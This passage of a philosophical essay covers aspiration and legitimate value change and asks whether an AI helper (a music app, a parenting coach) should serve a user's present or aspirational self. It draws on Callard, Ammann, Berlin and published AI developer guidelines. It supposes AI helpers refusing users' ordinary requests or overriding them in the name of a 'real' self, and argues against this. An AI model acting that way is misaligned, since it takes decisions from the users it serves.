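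It also depends on how the child responds. Two signs of change are that he no longer wants a win he hasn't earned and that he still asks for a game after the candy stops. MacIntyre says only "so we may hope" about the change and gives no evidence that candy usually produces it. Some children would presumably play for a year to get the candy, then never play again.

At first the child is not an aspirant, because the plan to learn chess is entirely the adult's. The music student who promises herself chocolate has her own reason for wanting to hear the symphony through. Even so, a reward for an adult can go wrong in the same way as the child's. Suppose the friend offers to buy the listener dinner after every concert she attends. The dinners help if they get her into the hall and she then listens, but if she starts choosing concerts because they are short, she is going for the dinner. A reward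 for each morning without shouting would be even easier for the parent to abuse, because he could earn it without practicing patience by leaving the room and letting his partner find the missing shoe.

A teacher's approval is also an inducement, though a good teacher gives it for progress in hearing the music. Callard thinks the value of music makes it right for a student to care about such approval, or to pinch herself to stay awake, but only because her aim is to respond fully to the music later. Wolfson objects that seeking a teacher's approval is not a way of appreciating music. That is true, but Callard needs only the weaker claim that it can be part of learning to appreciate music. The risk is that the student will learn to make the remarks the teacher likes, much as someone who plays chess for a reward may cheat.

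### What the aspirant must do herself

A helper who supplies so much may seem to have produced the new value. Callard states this worry as a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson, which resembles the skeptic's argument about Bill. Either the listener's new love of quartets follows from values she already had, in which case she has created nothing new, or it comes from accident or someone else's influence.

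Callard answers that the aspirant's later self sets the standard. In ordinary self-cultivation, the earlier self sets it. A smoker who resolves to quit has thought the matter over calmly, so his later self has reason to keep the resolution when he craves a cigarette. An aspirant's earlier self can't set the standard in this way because she does not yet understand the value. The listener tries to live up to the person who will love quartets, and her efforts now succeed or fail by that person's standards. The two selves are connected, but the new value does not have to follow from the old ones.

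Callard distinguishes what causes an action from what makes it a good one, so this does not mean that the future causes the past. The listener's present curiosity can cause her to put on a recording tonight, while the fuller appreciation she is working toward determines whether that was a good way to spend the evening.

On this account, helpers "assist, rather than substitute for, the activity of the agent herself." The friend can choose the recording and point out where the viola enters, but the listener has to hear it herself. Callard's reason, from her more general discussion of values, is that valuing something includes feeling, and judging that one ought to feel something does not tend to produce the feeling. The friend's judgment therefore can't make the listener love quartets, since even the listener's own judgment can't.

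Callard says less about how an aspirant should choose among people who offer to guide her. The later self can't correct anyone, so in practice the listener gets much of her idea of that self from her friend. If the friend's idea of a music lover is narrow or snobbish, the listener may adopt it without noticing.

Alcibiades, whose resolve in the *Symposium* fades whenever he leaves Socrates, shows how dependence on a helper can fail. Callard, whom Wolfson quotes, says Socrates did not make Alcibiades virtuous because "this is not something one person can do to another." Alcibiades had hoped it was, and thought Socrates would teach him everything he knew in return for sex. But Socrates' counteroffer would have required Alcibiades to do some of the thinking.

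Alcibiades needs just as much support each time, unlike a child on a bicycle, who needs less as she learns. Crockett cites a psychological study in which shame and guilt predicted motivation to change oneself. Alcibiades has plenty of shame, but he has not learned to find anything in philosophy that would keep him practicing it when he is alone.

A helper can look for the same pattern by noticing what the aspirant does when the helper is away. The listener might play a quartet while her friend is abroad, or she might not think of it. The parent might be gentle only on days when he has to report to his coach. A single relapse proves little, since the helper may have withdrawn too soon, as when a child falls off her bicycle because an adult let go too early. It is more worrying if, after a year of coaching, the parent still can't get through an ordinary week without his coach.

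### When a change of values is legitimate

A cult can offer members the same things as a good teacher: people to imitate, exercises, correction, rewards, and firm advice to persist. Something else must explain why most people approve only of the teacher. The researcher Nora Ammann offers an explanation in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), arguing that people's values are malleable and can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways.

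For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on whether the new value is good. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects there is something valuable in it and listens attentively for several weeks until he appreciates it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. To separate these cases, Ammann proposes two criteria, which are how far the person determined the process and whether they remained able to slow, stop or redirect it.

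A good teacher meets both criteria, though less easily than one might expect. MacIntyre's beginner has to subject his own tastes to standards he doesn't yet understand, which looks like giving up control. The listener keeps control in a more important sense, because she asked for the help, knows roughly what it is for, and can skip a week or find another teacher. The chess child is a harder case because he did not choose to learn chess, although he could stop by giving up some candy. Most people acquire their first values from adults in much this way, and few would call that illegitimate. Ammann presents the criteria as provisional and wants to test them on cases from parenting and education. One possible amendment would require an adult who shapes a child's values to also make the child better able to question them.

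The cult fails the test because its methods work by exploiting a new member's psychology, and they weaken the abilities she would need to reconsider. Her later statements that she is glad she joined are therefore poor evidence that she directed the change. The cult might pass a test based only on how the process started, since she may have gone to the first meeting freely.

An advertiser falls somewhere between the two. A concert hall might show the listener posters of elegant people enjoying quartets by candlelight. She can ignore them, so she can still correct her course. But if she had no interest in quartets before, the hall prompted her wish to enjoy them in order to sell tickets. Ammann describes a similar case as ambiguous. A recommendation system shows someone so many jazz videos that they become obsessed with jazz. They had no inkling of its value beforehand, and commercial incentives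 shaped what they saw. An advertisement that tells an already curious listener about Friday's program is closer to a teacher's help. One that works by making her ashamed of her taste is harder to defend, even if she can ignore it.

One objection is that people sometimes have good reason to give up the ability to stop. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if she can't halt in the middle. The parent might choose a week-long retreat that he can't easily leave, because he knows he would leave on the second day. Ammann sees the appeal of this argument and accepts that the criteria would exclude some changes many people would welcome, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. Ammann thinks it is worth excluding them to avoid much worse outcomes. The retreat seems acceptable if the parent understood the terms and the week has a fixed end, conditions that most cults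 don't meet.

The criteria do little to prevent a teacher from steering a student toward the teacher's tastes instead of the student's own goal, even if the student can quit at any time. Psychologists have studied something like this in couples.

### Partners as sculptors

*Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues, 1999) describes how a close partner can help someone become more like her ideal self. It calls this the "Michelangelo phenomenon", after the sculptor, who is said to have described sculpting as releasing a figure already inside the stone. *The Michelangelo Phenomenon* (Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro, 2009) reviews the research and describes the partner's contribution, called affirmation, as both seeing the person in ways that match her ideal and behaving in ways that draw it out. In its example, Mary wants to be more sociable, and her partner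 John steers the conversation at a dinner party so that she tells one of her most charming stories.

The four studies in the 1999 paper, which varied in participants and methods, found strong associations between how affirming people perceived their partners to be and how far they had moved toward their ideal selves. One study used pairs of friends to check people's reports about themselves. The first friend rated how affirming her dating partner was and how well she was doing at her goals, and the second friend rated the same things. When the second friend rated the partner as highly affirming, the first tended to report more progress. Rusbult and colleagues call these associations "sizeable", but their review gives no coefficients or sample sizes, so it doesn't show how much difference an affirming partner makes.

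In a later study, still unpublished at the time of the review, researchers videotaped married couples discussing a goal related to each person's ideal self. Trained coders rated how affirming each partner was, noting behavior such as offers of help or criticism of the goal. Four months later, people whose partners had been more affirming were more likely to say they had achieved their goals.

This is better evidence than a single questionnaire, because the coders rated behavior and did so before the outcome. But it does not show that affirmation caused the progress. Partners may be more encouraging about goals that are already going well, and people in happy relationships may find it easier to help each other and to get things done. Some people may also be easier to help. Research by Kumashiro, Rusbult and colleagues, including *To Think or to Do* (2007), found that the traits of both partners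 affect the process. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change how partners behave and see whether the other person makes more progress. The review cites an experiment on affirmation, but it concerned attraction to potential dates.

*The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being* (Drigotas, 2002) found strong links between the process and well-being among people in dating relationships. Drigotas measured both at the same time and followed up two months later only to see which couples had broken up. Happier people may see their partners as more affirming, so this study can't show which causes which either.

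Another study tested whether it matters which qualities a partner encourages. Participants rated 25 attributes, such as warm or talkative, on how desirable each was for people of their age and sex, whether it was part of their ideal self, and whether their partner promoted it. The researchers then calculated how closely the partner's behavior matched the participant's ideal, and how closely it matched what was generally desirable. Only the match with the participant's ideal predicted movement toward that ideal and the couple's well-being. If Mary wants to get fit, John helps her more by supporting her exercise plan than by praising her taste in clothes.

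Partners also help by seeing each other accurately. Rusbult and colleagues report that people benefit when a partner sees them as they see themselves, and that this adds to the benefit of affirmation. The parent's partner could tell him that he is usually gentle at bedtime and loses his temper at ten to eight in the morning, and ask what is different about bedtime. That might help more than telling him he is already patient, which he would have trouble believing.

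In the Pygmalion phenomenon, a partner pushes someone toward the partner's own ideal, regardless of what that person wants to become. Rusbult and colleagues report that this is associated with lower well-being for the person and the couple. The evidence is again correlational, and people who are unhappy with their partners may be more likely to try to change them. But it doesn't support partners who think they know better than the other person what is good for them.

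The distinction is harder to apply to an aspirant. Participants in this research had ideals such as completing medical school and learning fluent Dutch, and they could say which attributes belonged to their ideal selves. The listener can say only that she wants to hear what her friend heard. Callard would also reject the idea of a finished figure waiting in the stone, since she thinks an aspirant may have "as yet, no real you" to uncover. Someone has to help the listener fill in her ideal, and her friend will naturally draw on their own love of music.

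Rusbult and colleagues also found that when a partner already had key elements of a person's ideal, the partner was more affirming and the person moved further toward that ideal. This suggests that the friend is well suited to help the listener. It also means that, at first, neither may know whether the friend is serving the listener's ideal or the friend's own. The difference may become clear only when their tastes diverge. If the friend loves Bartók and the listener keeps asking for more Haydn, the friend can help her hear more in Haydn or keep bringing her back to Bartók.

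## Whether a helper should serve the present self or the aspirational self

Sooner or later, an aspirant asks her helper for something that does not fit her aspiration. Suppose the quartet listener has asked an AI music app to help her come to love quartets. After a bad day at work, she asks it for pop songs she has known since school. A few months later, she tells it to stop suggesting quartets. Or suppose the short-tempered parent uses an AI coach. One evening he tells it how impossible his daughter was that morning and says he only wants to vent.

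Friends and teachers get requests like these too, but an AI helper may be on hand for nearly all of them. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected people to turn to AI assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals, and thought assistants could influence "who we want to be and to become." A helper could put the aspirational self first, put the present self first, or refuse to choose on the grounds that there is only one person to serve.

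### Putting the aspirational self first

The case for the aspirational self has four steps:

1. The aspirant has asked for help in changing.
2. If a helper caters to her present tastes, they will stay as they are.
3. Keeping someone as she is, after she has asked for help in changing, obstructs her and so harms her.
4. So when her present wishes conflict with what her aspirational self would want, the helper should serve the aspirational self.

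The listener asked for help, but it is less clear how much. Someone who hires a piano teacher has not asked the teacher to keep her from playing cards. A defender of the argument can reply that reluctance is what an aspirant needs help with. If the listener could count on wanting a quartet every evening, she would hardly need an app to choose one. Her request therefore probably covered some tired evenings, but it may not have covered all of them, and she may not have wanted the app to refuse her anything.

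One evening of pop also probably wouldn't keep her tastes as they are, or undo three months of listening. The claim is more plausible over a longer period. An app that chooses music by what she has played most will offer her a little more pop after each bad day, until she has to go looking for quartets. Ammann, who proposes criteria for legitimate value change, gives the example of George, who asks an AI assistant what hobby to take up. If the assistant matches its suggestions to the values George already has, he is less likely to find anything he would have to learn to value, so his range narrows even though nobody has refused him anything.

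Ammann also argues that obstructing a legitimate change of values can be a harm in itself. Most people would call a society authoritarian if it systematically or arbitrarily kept its members from aspirational pursuits. Ammann's explanation is that preventing people from coming to value new things can violate two kinds of freedom. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. For Charles Taylor, they are free to the extent that they have determined the shape of their own lives.

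Ammann finds further support in three older arguments. Kant's categorical imperative implies that anyone who wants to protect her own ability to change her values should want to protect other people's too. People designing a society without knowing their place in it, as John Rawls imagined, would protect that ability for everyone. And John Stuart Mill argued that people should leave themselves room to change their minds about what is valuable, since they have often been wrong about it.

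Mill's argument suits the listener well, because she suspects she has been wrong about quartets. But it protects her just as much if she later suspects she was wrong to pursue them. Pettit's idea of freedom would also count against an app that refused her pop songs because of its view of her better self. Ammann is concerned with people and institutions that stand in the way of change. An app would do that if it quietly stopped offering quartets, but not by playing pop when she asks for it. Ammann's argument therefore supports a duty to keep quartets available to her, which is much weaker than a duty to make her listen to them.

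To act on the conclusion, the helper would also have to know what the aspirational self would want. Plenty of people who love quartets put on pop songs after a bad day, and the listener has never said that she hopes to stop. If the helper assumes that her aspirational self would want a quartet tonight, it is serving a stricter person than the one she has said she wants to become.

Callard claims that an aspirant's later self sets the standard for her present efforts. A defender of serving the aspirational self could appeal to this claim, but setting the standard for someone's efforts doesn't confer authority over them. For example, the standards of chess masters determine whether a beginner's moves are good, but that doesn't give any master the right to move her pieces.

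### Putting the present self first

One of several independent arguments for serving the present self is that only the present person can give or withdraw consent. The woman who loves quartets does not exist yet, so she cannot authorize anything. The listener did ask for help in January, but she is the one who would have to sit through a slow movement tonight, and she has now asked for something else.

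The listener's request in January could also count as consent, since people often bind themselves in advance. Someone going to a party may give a friend her car keys and tell him not to return them if she has been drinking. He is right to keep them even if she later asks for them back. But her instruction was specific and covered one night, and other people's lives may have depended on it. The listener's request was much vaguer. She could make it more like the party guest's by telling the app to hold back pop songs until nine on weeknights. The app would then have her consent to make her wait, as long as she had a reasonable way to cancel.

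The aspirational self may also never exist. The listener may find that she isn't very interested in quartets after all, and the app will have used up her evenings for the sake of a self she never became. Saving for a pension is sensible despite a similar risk, that the saver will die before she can collect it. But a pension is useful to almost anyone who reaches seventy, whereas much of the benefit of a year of reluctant listening depends on coming to love the music. This gives a helper a reason to keep the sacrifices small while it's doubtful that the aspiration will succeed, such as half an hour of quartets most evenings rather than a year without any other music.

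The helper also can't rely on later gratitude to show that it chose well. The listener will probably be grateful if the app presses quartets on her until she loves them, but she may be just as content if it lets her go back to pop, like Ullmann-Margalit's man, who was happy after becoming as boring as he had feared.

Finally, present enjoyment counts. This evening is as much a part of the listener's life as any evening five years from now, and songs she loves would improve it. She has shown that she will give up some enjoyment for the sake of quartets, but she should decide how much. If Wolfson is right that pleasure is part of how people learn to value something, a helper that plays a quartet instead of the songs she wanted might even set her back by making her resent quartets.

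These are strong reasons not to override the listener, but weaker reasons to attend only to her latest request. She asked for more help than a search box gives, and an app that took quartets into account only when she mentioned them would not provide it.

### Coercion in the name of a real self

The best-known warning against serving an ideal self, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, is about governments. It describes how the wish to be one's own master can turn into a defense of coercion. People notice themselves giving in to impulses they would rather resist, and come to believe they have a higher, rational self and a lower self that needs discipline. Someone else can then claim to know the higher self better than they do. A ruler may identify it with something larger than any individual, such as a nation or a class, then bully people in the name of what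 they "really" want and insist that they are free.

Berlin accepted that it can sometimes be right to force people to do what they would choose if they understood more. He objected to the further claim that, because their real selves have agreed, nobody is forcing them. He called it a monstrous impersonation to equate what a person would choose if he were something he is not, or is not yet, with what he actually chooses, and an aspirant is not yet the aspirational self.

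If the music app answers the listener's request for pop with a slow movement and tells her that this is what she really wants, it makes the same mistake as Berlin's rulers on a small scale. The app can't imprison her, and she chose her ideal herself, while the rulers' subjects did not choose theirs. Both differences matter, and ten minutes of the wrong music is not oppression. But she has described only part of her ideal, and the app has to fill in the rest. It would be more honest for the app to tell her that it is not doing what she asked, though it would then need a good reason for refusing her, which would be hard to find.

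Berlin's argument leaves open when it might be acceptable to override a person's wishes and admit to doing so. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks which kinds of paternalism are easiest to justify. Ben-Moshe defines paternalism as limiting someone's liberty or interfering with her decisions, against her will or without regard to her values, for her own good. Refusing to play the listener's pop songs for the sake of her aspiration would be paternalistic in a minor way, but it would not be paternalistic to suggest a quartet and let her choose.

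A paternalist who thinks someone has judged wrongly needs a standard to judge by. External paternalism takes its standard from outside the person's outlook. For example, a doctor might give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, and justify this by saying that society considers the patient's religious beliefs mistaken. Internal paternalism overrides a person's choice in favor of what that person's ideal or true self would want. Ben-Moshe's example is Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old man who has broken his neck in a riding accident and will need a ventilator for life. A few days after the accident, he asks the hospital to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can appeal to values that Mr. R. has long lived by.

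Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, but takes seriously the objection that it may feel no better to the person subjected to it. If doctors treat a man against his will, he may not care whether they did it for society's values or for those of his ideal self. Ben-Moshe replies that it matters whether he could come to accept the standard by thinking it through. If he could, the doctors are anticipating a judgment he could reach himself. They should therefore leave his ability to deliberate intact, and if he still wants to die after having time to talk things over, they should accept that this may be what he really wants. Ben-Moshe does not claim that the benefits of internal paternalism outweigh its risks, one of which is that paternalists will mistake their own values for the other person's.

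Overriding the listener for the sake of the love of quartets she hopes to acquire would be internal paternalism, since the ideal is hers. But the argument for it is weaker than the argument for overriding Mr. R. Ben-Moshe's ideal self is just the present person with a fuller imagination or more coherent judgments. The listener's aspirational self holds a value that she does not yet hold and, if Callard is right, cannot acquire just by thinking. She can recognize that someone who loved quartets would judge them better than she does, which gives her a reason to take advice. But while there is a record of what Mr. R. told his wife, there is no record of what the listener will think when she loves quartets.

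The case for internal paternalism is stronger when someone is failing by standards he already holds. Suppose a parent believes that he should not shout at his children. A partner who sends him out of the kitchen when he is about to shout is enforcing a judgment he will make himself within five minutes. Internal paternalism therefore suits self-cultivation better than aspiration, because an aspiring person does not yet fully grasp the value she is pursuing, and the less she grasps it, the less reason anyone has to override her in its name.

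### Serving the work of aspiring

The third position holds that the helper serves one person, not two selves. The wish to change is itself a present wish, so a helper that supports it is serving the present person. On the evening when the listener asks for pop, she still wants to come to love quartets, and a helper that ignores this neglects something she wants. On this view, the helper should support her in aspiring, along with whatever else she is trying to do.

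This changes what counts as help. An aspirant needs practice, but she also needs rest and the chance to notice what she has begun to enjoy. She has to be free to give up, or to revise her idea of the value, as the listener does if she turns out to prefer Haydn to Bartók. The listener is trying to find out whether quartets are worth loving, which would make no sense if she could accept only one answer.

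The position depends on the aspirant really having the wish, and she may not. If she professes it only because other people approve of it, as Thomason suspects some people do, a helper has little aspiration to serve. Even a sincere wish comes and goes, and after a bad day the listener may not feel hers at all. She may well still have it, as a worn-out parent still loves their child, but a helper that relies on this has to distinguish a wish she temporarily doesn't feel from one she no longer has.

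If her wish to change is real and she wants the pop songs too, the fact that she is one person doesn't settle what the app should play. The wish to change shouldn't win just because it is a second-order desire, which might be thought to represent her better than a passing craving does. Second-order desires can be misguided too, like the ones behind the projects Wolfson took up out of guilt. A tired person may wish she didn't want to rest, even though she needs to.

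So the third position still leaves a conflict, but between two wishes of one person instead of two selves. That is an improvement because the listener can resolve it herself. A helper that has to judge between a present person and a future one cannot ask the future one, so it ends up speaking for her. If both wishes belong to the listener, the app can ask her what she would like to do about them.

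Asking does not always work. Someone who wants a song at the end of a bad day does not want a question about her long-term goals. An app that asked every time would be nagging her, so it needs to guess right on most evenings. A helper could also return to the first position by deciding that the listener's aspiration requires a quartet tonight and overruling her for the sake of the activity. Berlin's objection would apply to that as well. The third position therefore needs a further rule that if the helper and the aspirant disagree about what her aspiration requires, the helper may tell her so, but she decides.

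Aspirants are entitled to decide for themselves, even though they are often wrong about what they need and rely on teachers for that reason. A violin teacher may know that a pupil should practice scales this week and tell her so firmly. If she plays fiddle tunes instead, he can explain how this will set her back, or even stop teaching her, but he does not prevent her from playing them.

### Three requests

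On the first bad evening, the positions lead to similar choices. A helper that puts the present self first will play the pop songs, and so will one that serves the work of aspiring, because a night off does the listener very little harm and making her feel that she had failed might do more. A helper that puts the aspirational self first might play a quartet or propose one slow movement before the pop. But a sensible defender of that position could agree that the lover of quartets she hopes to become would let her off tonight.

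The differences are clearer by the fifth evening of pop in a row. A helper that served only her latest requests would keep playing pop and never mention quartets. One that served her aspirational self would by now be refusing or bargaining. A helper that served her aspiring would play what she asked for, then mention at a better moment, such as Saturday morning, that she hasn't played a quartet all week, and ask whether she would like one that evening or a longer break. She might say that work has been dreadful and she will start again next month. She might also realize that she has been avoiding a piece she dislikes, and then the app could find her another.

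The parent who wants to vent is asking for company, and it is harder to say how that bears on his aspiration. A helper that put his aspirational self first would steer him toward seeing the morning as his daughter saw it, as a patient parent would try to do, even though he has just asked it not to. A helper that put his present self first would listen and agree that mornings are hard. Under the third position, the helper should also listen, at least tonight. He may be able to think about his daughter's side once he has told his own, and if he gets a lesson every time he admits to a bad morning, he may stop admitting to them. But the helper can listen without agreeing that his daughter was impossible. If he complains in the same words every evening for a month, the venting may have become a way of rehearsing his anger, and the coach should bring that up when he is calm.

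None of the three positions mentions the parent's children, who have to live with his temper whichever self the coach serves. If he says that he badly frightened his daughter, or that he grabbed her, the coach has a reason to speak up because he may be hurting her. It would have the same reason if he had never wanted to be patient, so appealing to what his better self would want would misstate it.

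The first position is much weaker once the listener says to stop, because it relied on her request for help in changing, and she is now withdrawing that request. If a defender dismissed this as expected reluctance, the same reasoning would justify ignoring her every time she said it. Under the present-self position, the helper should stop at once. The same is true under the third position, because without her wish to love quartets there is no aspiring to serve. The helper may ask whether she means for now or for good, since the answer affects what it should do next month, but it should not make her justify herself before it stops. If she had asked in January for one reminder of her reasons in case she ever wanted to quit, the app could give her that reminder and then stop.

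### What the developers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models, lists several things for Claude to consider in a request, including the person's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her wellbeing. The listener's pop songs are an immediate desire. A final goal in this sense is the purpose behind a request, and she does not want pop for the sake of quartets, so her love of quartets would have to count as part of her long-term flourishing. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to that "without being paternalistic or dishonest."

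Anthropic's guidance on reliance bears more directly on aspirants. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but Anthropic treats the case differently if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. A stated wish to change therefore alters what counts as helping, much as the third position holds.

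The test of reflection is harder to apply to someone whose judgment is still forming. If the listener reflected tonight, she could say whether she minds letting an app choose her recordings, but not whether she would mind once she loved quartets and had her own opinions about performers. If Claude tried to infer what that later person would endorse, it would be speaking for someone who does not exist. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. This advice fits better with considering what the present person would endorse on reflection, including her wish to change.

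Askell and colleagues also want Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People tend to see flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, moralizing as disrespectful, and supporting a person's growth as a form of care. These descriptions are sound, but they don't settle how Claude should respond to the listener's week of pop. Playing the songs for a fifth evening could be respectful or enabling, and mentioning quartets on Saturday could be supportive or moralizing. Claude would have to judge from what it knew of her. Askell and colleagues generally prefer such judgment to strict rules, even though it is less predictable. They are more definite about the parent's request. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about the other support in his life. It could hear the parent out and then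 ask whether he has told his partner about the morning.

An earlier version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), put more emphasis on instructions. OpenAI aimed to maximize users' autonomy and avoid paternalism, and it told its models to follow a user's later instruction over an earlier one when the two conflicted. On its own, this rule seems to favor the present self. But OpenAI also told its models to lean toward treating earlier context as relevant when they could not tell whether the user had changed the subject. A request for pop tonight need not contradict a plan to learn to love quartets, so a model could follow both rules by playing the songs and keeping the plan. If the user said "Stop suggesting quartets," that would contradict the plan, and the model should follow the later instruction.

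OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously, and gave human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons. Similar reasoning would count against a model that tried to improve a listener who had only asked it for a song.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions do not address. The revised document has five underlying values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).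 Another is human agency, which involves strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added guidance on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone intends. Under such guidance, an aspiration that a user mentioned in January could affect how a model understands her requests in March.

The revision may not change much in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them philosophically and practically similar. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The listener's fifth evening of pop is a difficult case because there are decent reasons both for mentioning quartets and for leaving her alone.

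In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argue that work on AI alignment has concentrated on preventing harm, and that developers should also build systems that actively support human flourishing. They recognize that this could turn into paternalism. Such a system might rely on hidden value judgments and push users toward a limited set of values, with kindness as the justification. By their count, more than a billion people use AI systems each month, so one company's idea of a patient parent could reach many families.

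To guard against this, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which a person permits a system to help her act today in keeping with her own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets those goals for her or enforces them. People should be able to choose a system that just follows instructions or one that fosters their long-term development. This leaves the decision with the aspirant, as the third position does, and rules out a campaign to make someone love quartets if she never asked for one.

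But consent is more complicated for an aspirant than for someone whose goals are settled. A person who authorizes an app to hold her to a savings plan knows roughly what she has agreed to, but an aspirant authorizes help toward something she cannot yet describe, so the system will have to supply some of the details. And if signing up in January bound her for the year, the app could use that authorization to overrule her later. She still consents to the guidance only if she can change its terms as she learns more about what she agreed to.

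She can set some of those terms in advance. She might tell the app to play whatever she asks for after a bad day, without comment, and to mention quartets no more than once a week. The parent might tell his coach to listen in the evenings and save its questions for Sunday. Terms like these would prevent many ordinary conflicts and spare a tired person from explaining herself. They would be less useful if the listener began to talk as though she had never cared about quartets. The app would then have to decide whether to hold her to her earlier values or follow the ones she now stated, a difficulty Benjamin Lang calls the Anchoring Problem.

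## How a helper can tell a lapse from a real change of values

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, raises the Anchoring Problem for personalized AI advisers, which try to help people live better by their own standards. A generic adviser would apply one creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, to everyone. Lang thinks aspirants have reason to prefer a personalized adviser, because a generic one would respond to every doubt about its creed by defending it, leaving the person no room to grow. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, had already proposed training language models on a person's own writing and other information about her, so that the models could infer her values and account for changes in her morality. But such an adviser needs a way to recognize those changes.

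### Two models of one person

Lang's adviser would begin with what the user says about herself in questionnaires or interviews, and might also use her online activity or fitness tracker data. Lang favors combining self-reports with behavioral records because people can be wrong about themselves and the records can leave out a lot. The adviser would then build one model of the user as she is now and another of her aspirational self. When she asks for advice, it would compare the models and give the answer it predicts will do most to narrow the gap between them.

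The first model of the quartet listener might include the pop songs she has known since school, the slow movement she keeps abandoning and her growing fondness for Haydn. The second would describe someone who hears what her friend hears, but it would lack most of the details. An aspirational self may also be romanticized or contradictory, and it changes as the person learns, so the adviser must be able to revise both models.

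Lang holds that the adviser should never need to choose between the two models, because its job is always to help the user move from the first toward the second. The second model should also include her wishes about how to make that change. For example, someone may hope to lose 20 pounds by Christmas, but not in a single month by any means necessary. Any terms the listener sets for bad evenings would also go in the second model, though she may not know what terms she wants until she has had a bad evening.

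### The lapsed vegetarian

In Lang's example, a user who is a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host, who offers a meat dish. The user asks the adviser whether to eat it, and the adviser mentions the user's hope of being a vegetarian again. The user replies that this is not who they are or who they want to be. They are rejecting the adviser's description of them, not just asking to make an exception for one night.

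When a user denies holding a value that the adviser's model attributes to them, there are three possible explanations. The model may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the user once spoke of eating more thoughtfully and the adviser took this to mean giving up meat. The user's values may have changed since then. Or the user may still hold the old values and be denying it, sincerely or not, to excuse a lapse. The adviser should correct its model in the first case and update it in the second. In the third, it should keep the model and help the user live up to those values.

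Lang suggests listening for whether users say they "have never" held a value or that they "no longer" hold it. The first suggests that the helper's model of the user was mistaken, and the second suggests a real change. But this works only if users are truthful and know themselves fairly well, and someone excusing a lapse may use either phrase.

An adviser could avoid having to tell a lapse from a real change by always holding users to the values they started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor. But it would then fail everyone who really changed. People revise their wills and divorce their spouses, and hardly anyone thinks that their earlier wishes should always prevail. An aspirant may also come to understand a value better and find that it no longer appeals to her. If the listener finally heard what her friend heard in quartets and did not much care for it, an app that held her to her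 original goal would keep recommending them.

The opposite policy, chasing the horizon, is to accept whatever values the user now professes. Suppose a vegetarian renounces vegetarianism at every barbecue and returns to it every Monday. An adviser following this policy would agree with them each time, so it would not help them at the barbecues, when they need it.

A lapse is hard to tell from a real change of values because an excuse can sound exactly like an argument. Lang discusses a person who finds their utilitarian adviser's advice too demanding and then adopts a milder moral view. This person may have discovered what they believed all along, or they may have found the theory intolerably hard to live by and concluded from this that it is too demanding for anyone. Lang thinks an adviser should be suspicious of that step, because living up to one's values often feels too hard at the time.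 The short-tempered parent takes a similar step if he decides, after a terrible morning, that patience just means letting children walk all over you.

### Two ways of valuing

Callard's account of akrasia explains why the vegetarian may not be able to settle the matter by thinking harder about what they care about. In an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine 3:AM, she considers a dieter who eats a cookie she knows she would do better not to eat. The dieter acts intentionally, so she must have a reason, presumably that the cookie is tasty. The usual explanation is that she acts on the weaker of two reasons. Callard objects that the dieter already counted the taste when she concluded that her health mattered more, so treating it as a reason to eat the cookie would count it twice.

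Callard concludes that the dieter must act on a reason she could not include in her deliberation. This can happen in an intrinsic conflict, when someone has two ways of valuing that she cannot weigh together. Lang illustrates an ordinary, or extrinsic, conflict with one day in a town that has fine hiking trails and a world-class orchestra. A visitor cannot enjoy both, but can appreciate both while deciding. In an intrinsic conflict, each desire gets in the way of the other. *Aspiration summary* (2023), a reader's guide to Callard's book, quotes her example of generously hoping for someone's happiness while resentfully wishing to see him suffer. Lang compares such conflicts to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once.

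The vegetarian's dominant perspective is the one they endorse when they deliberate. From that perspective, the taste of meat is irrelevant to whether they should eat it, but from their subordinate perspective it is what counts. When they lapse, they act on a reason that their deliberation excluded, so they can sincerely say that they knew better. The parent may be in the same position. At ten to eight he sees only that they are late, but in the evening he can see that his daughter was learning to tie a lace.

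On this account, lapses are a normal part of aspiring, because the new value is not yet fully the aspirant's own and the old way of valuing remains. Callard told Marshall that akrasia is a sign of intrinsic conflict someone has left unresolved, and that aspiring is the way to resolve it. An adviser should therefore expect the parent to shout sometimes, and shouting alone is poor evidence that he has stopped wanting to be patient.

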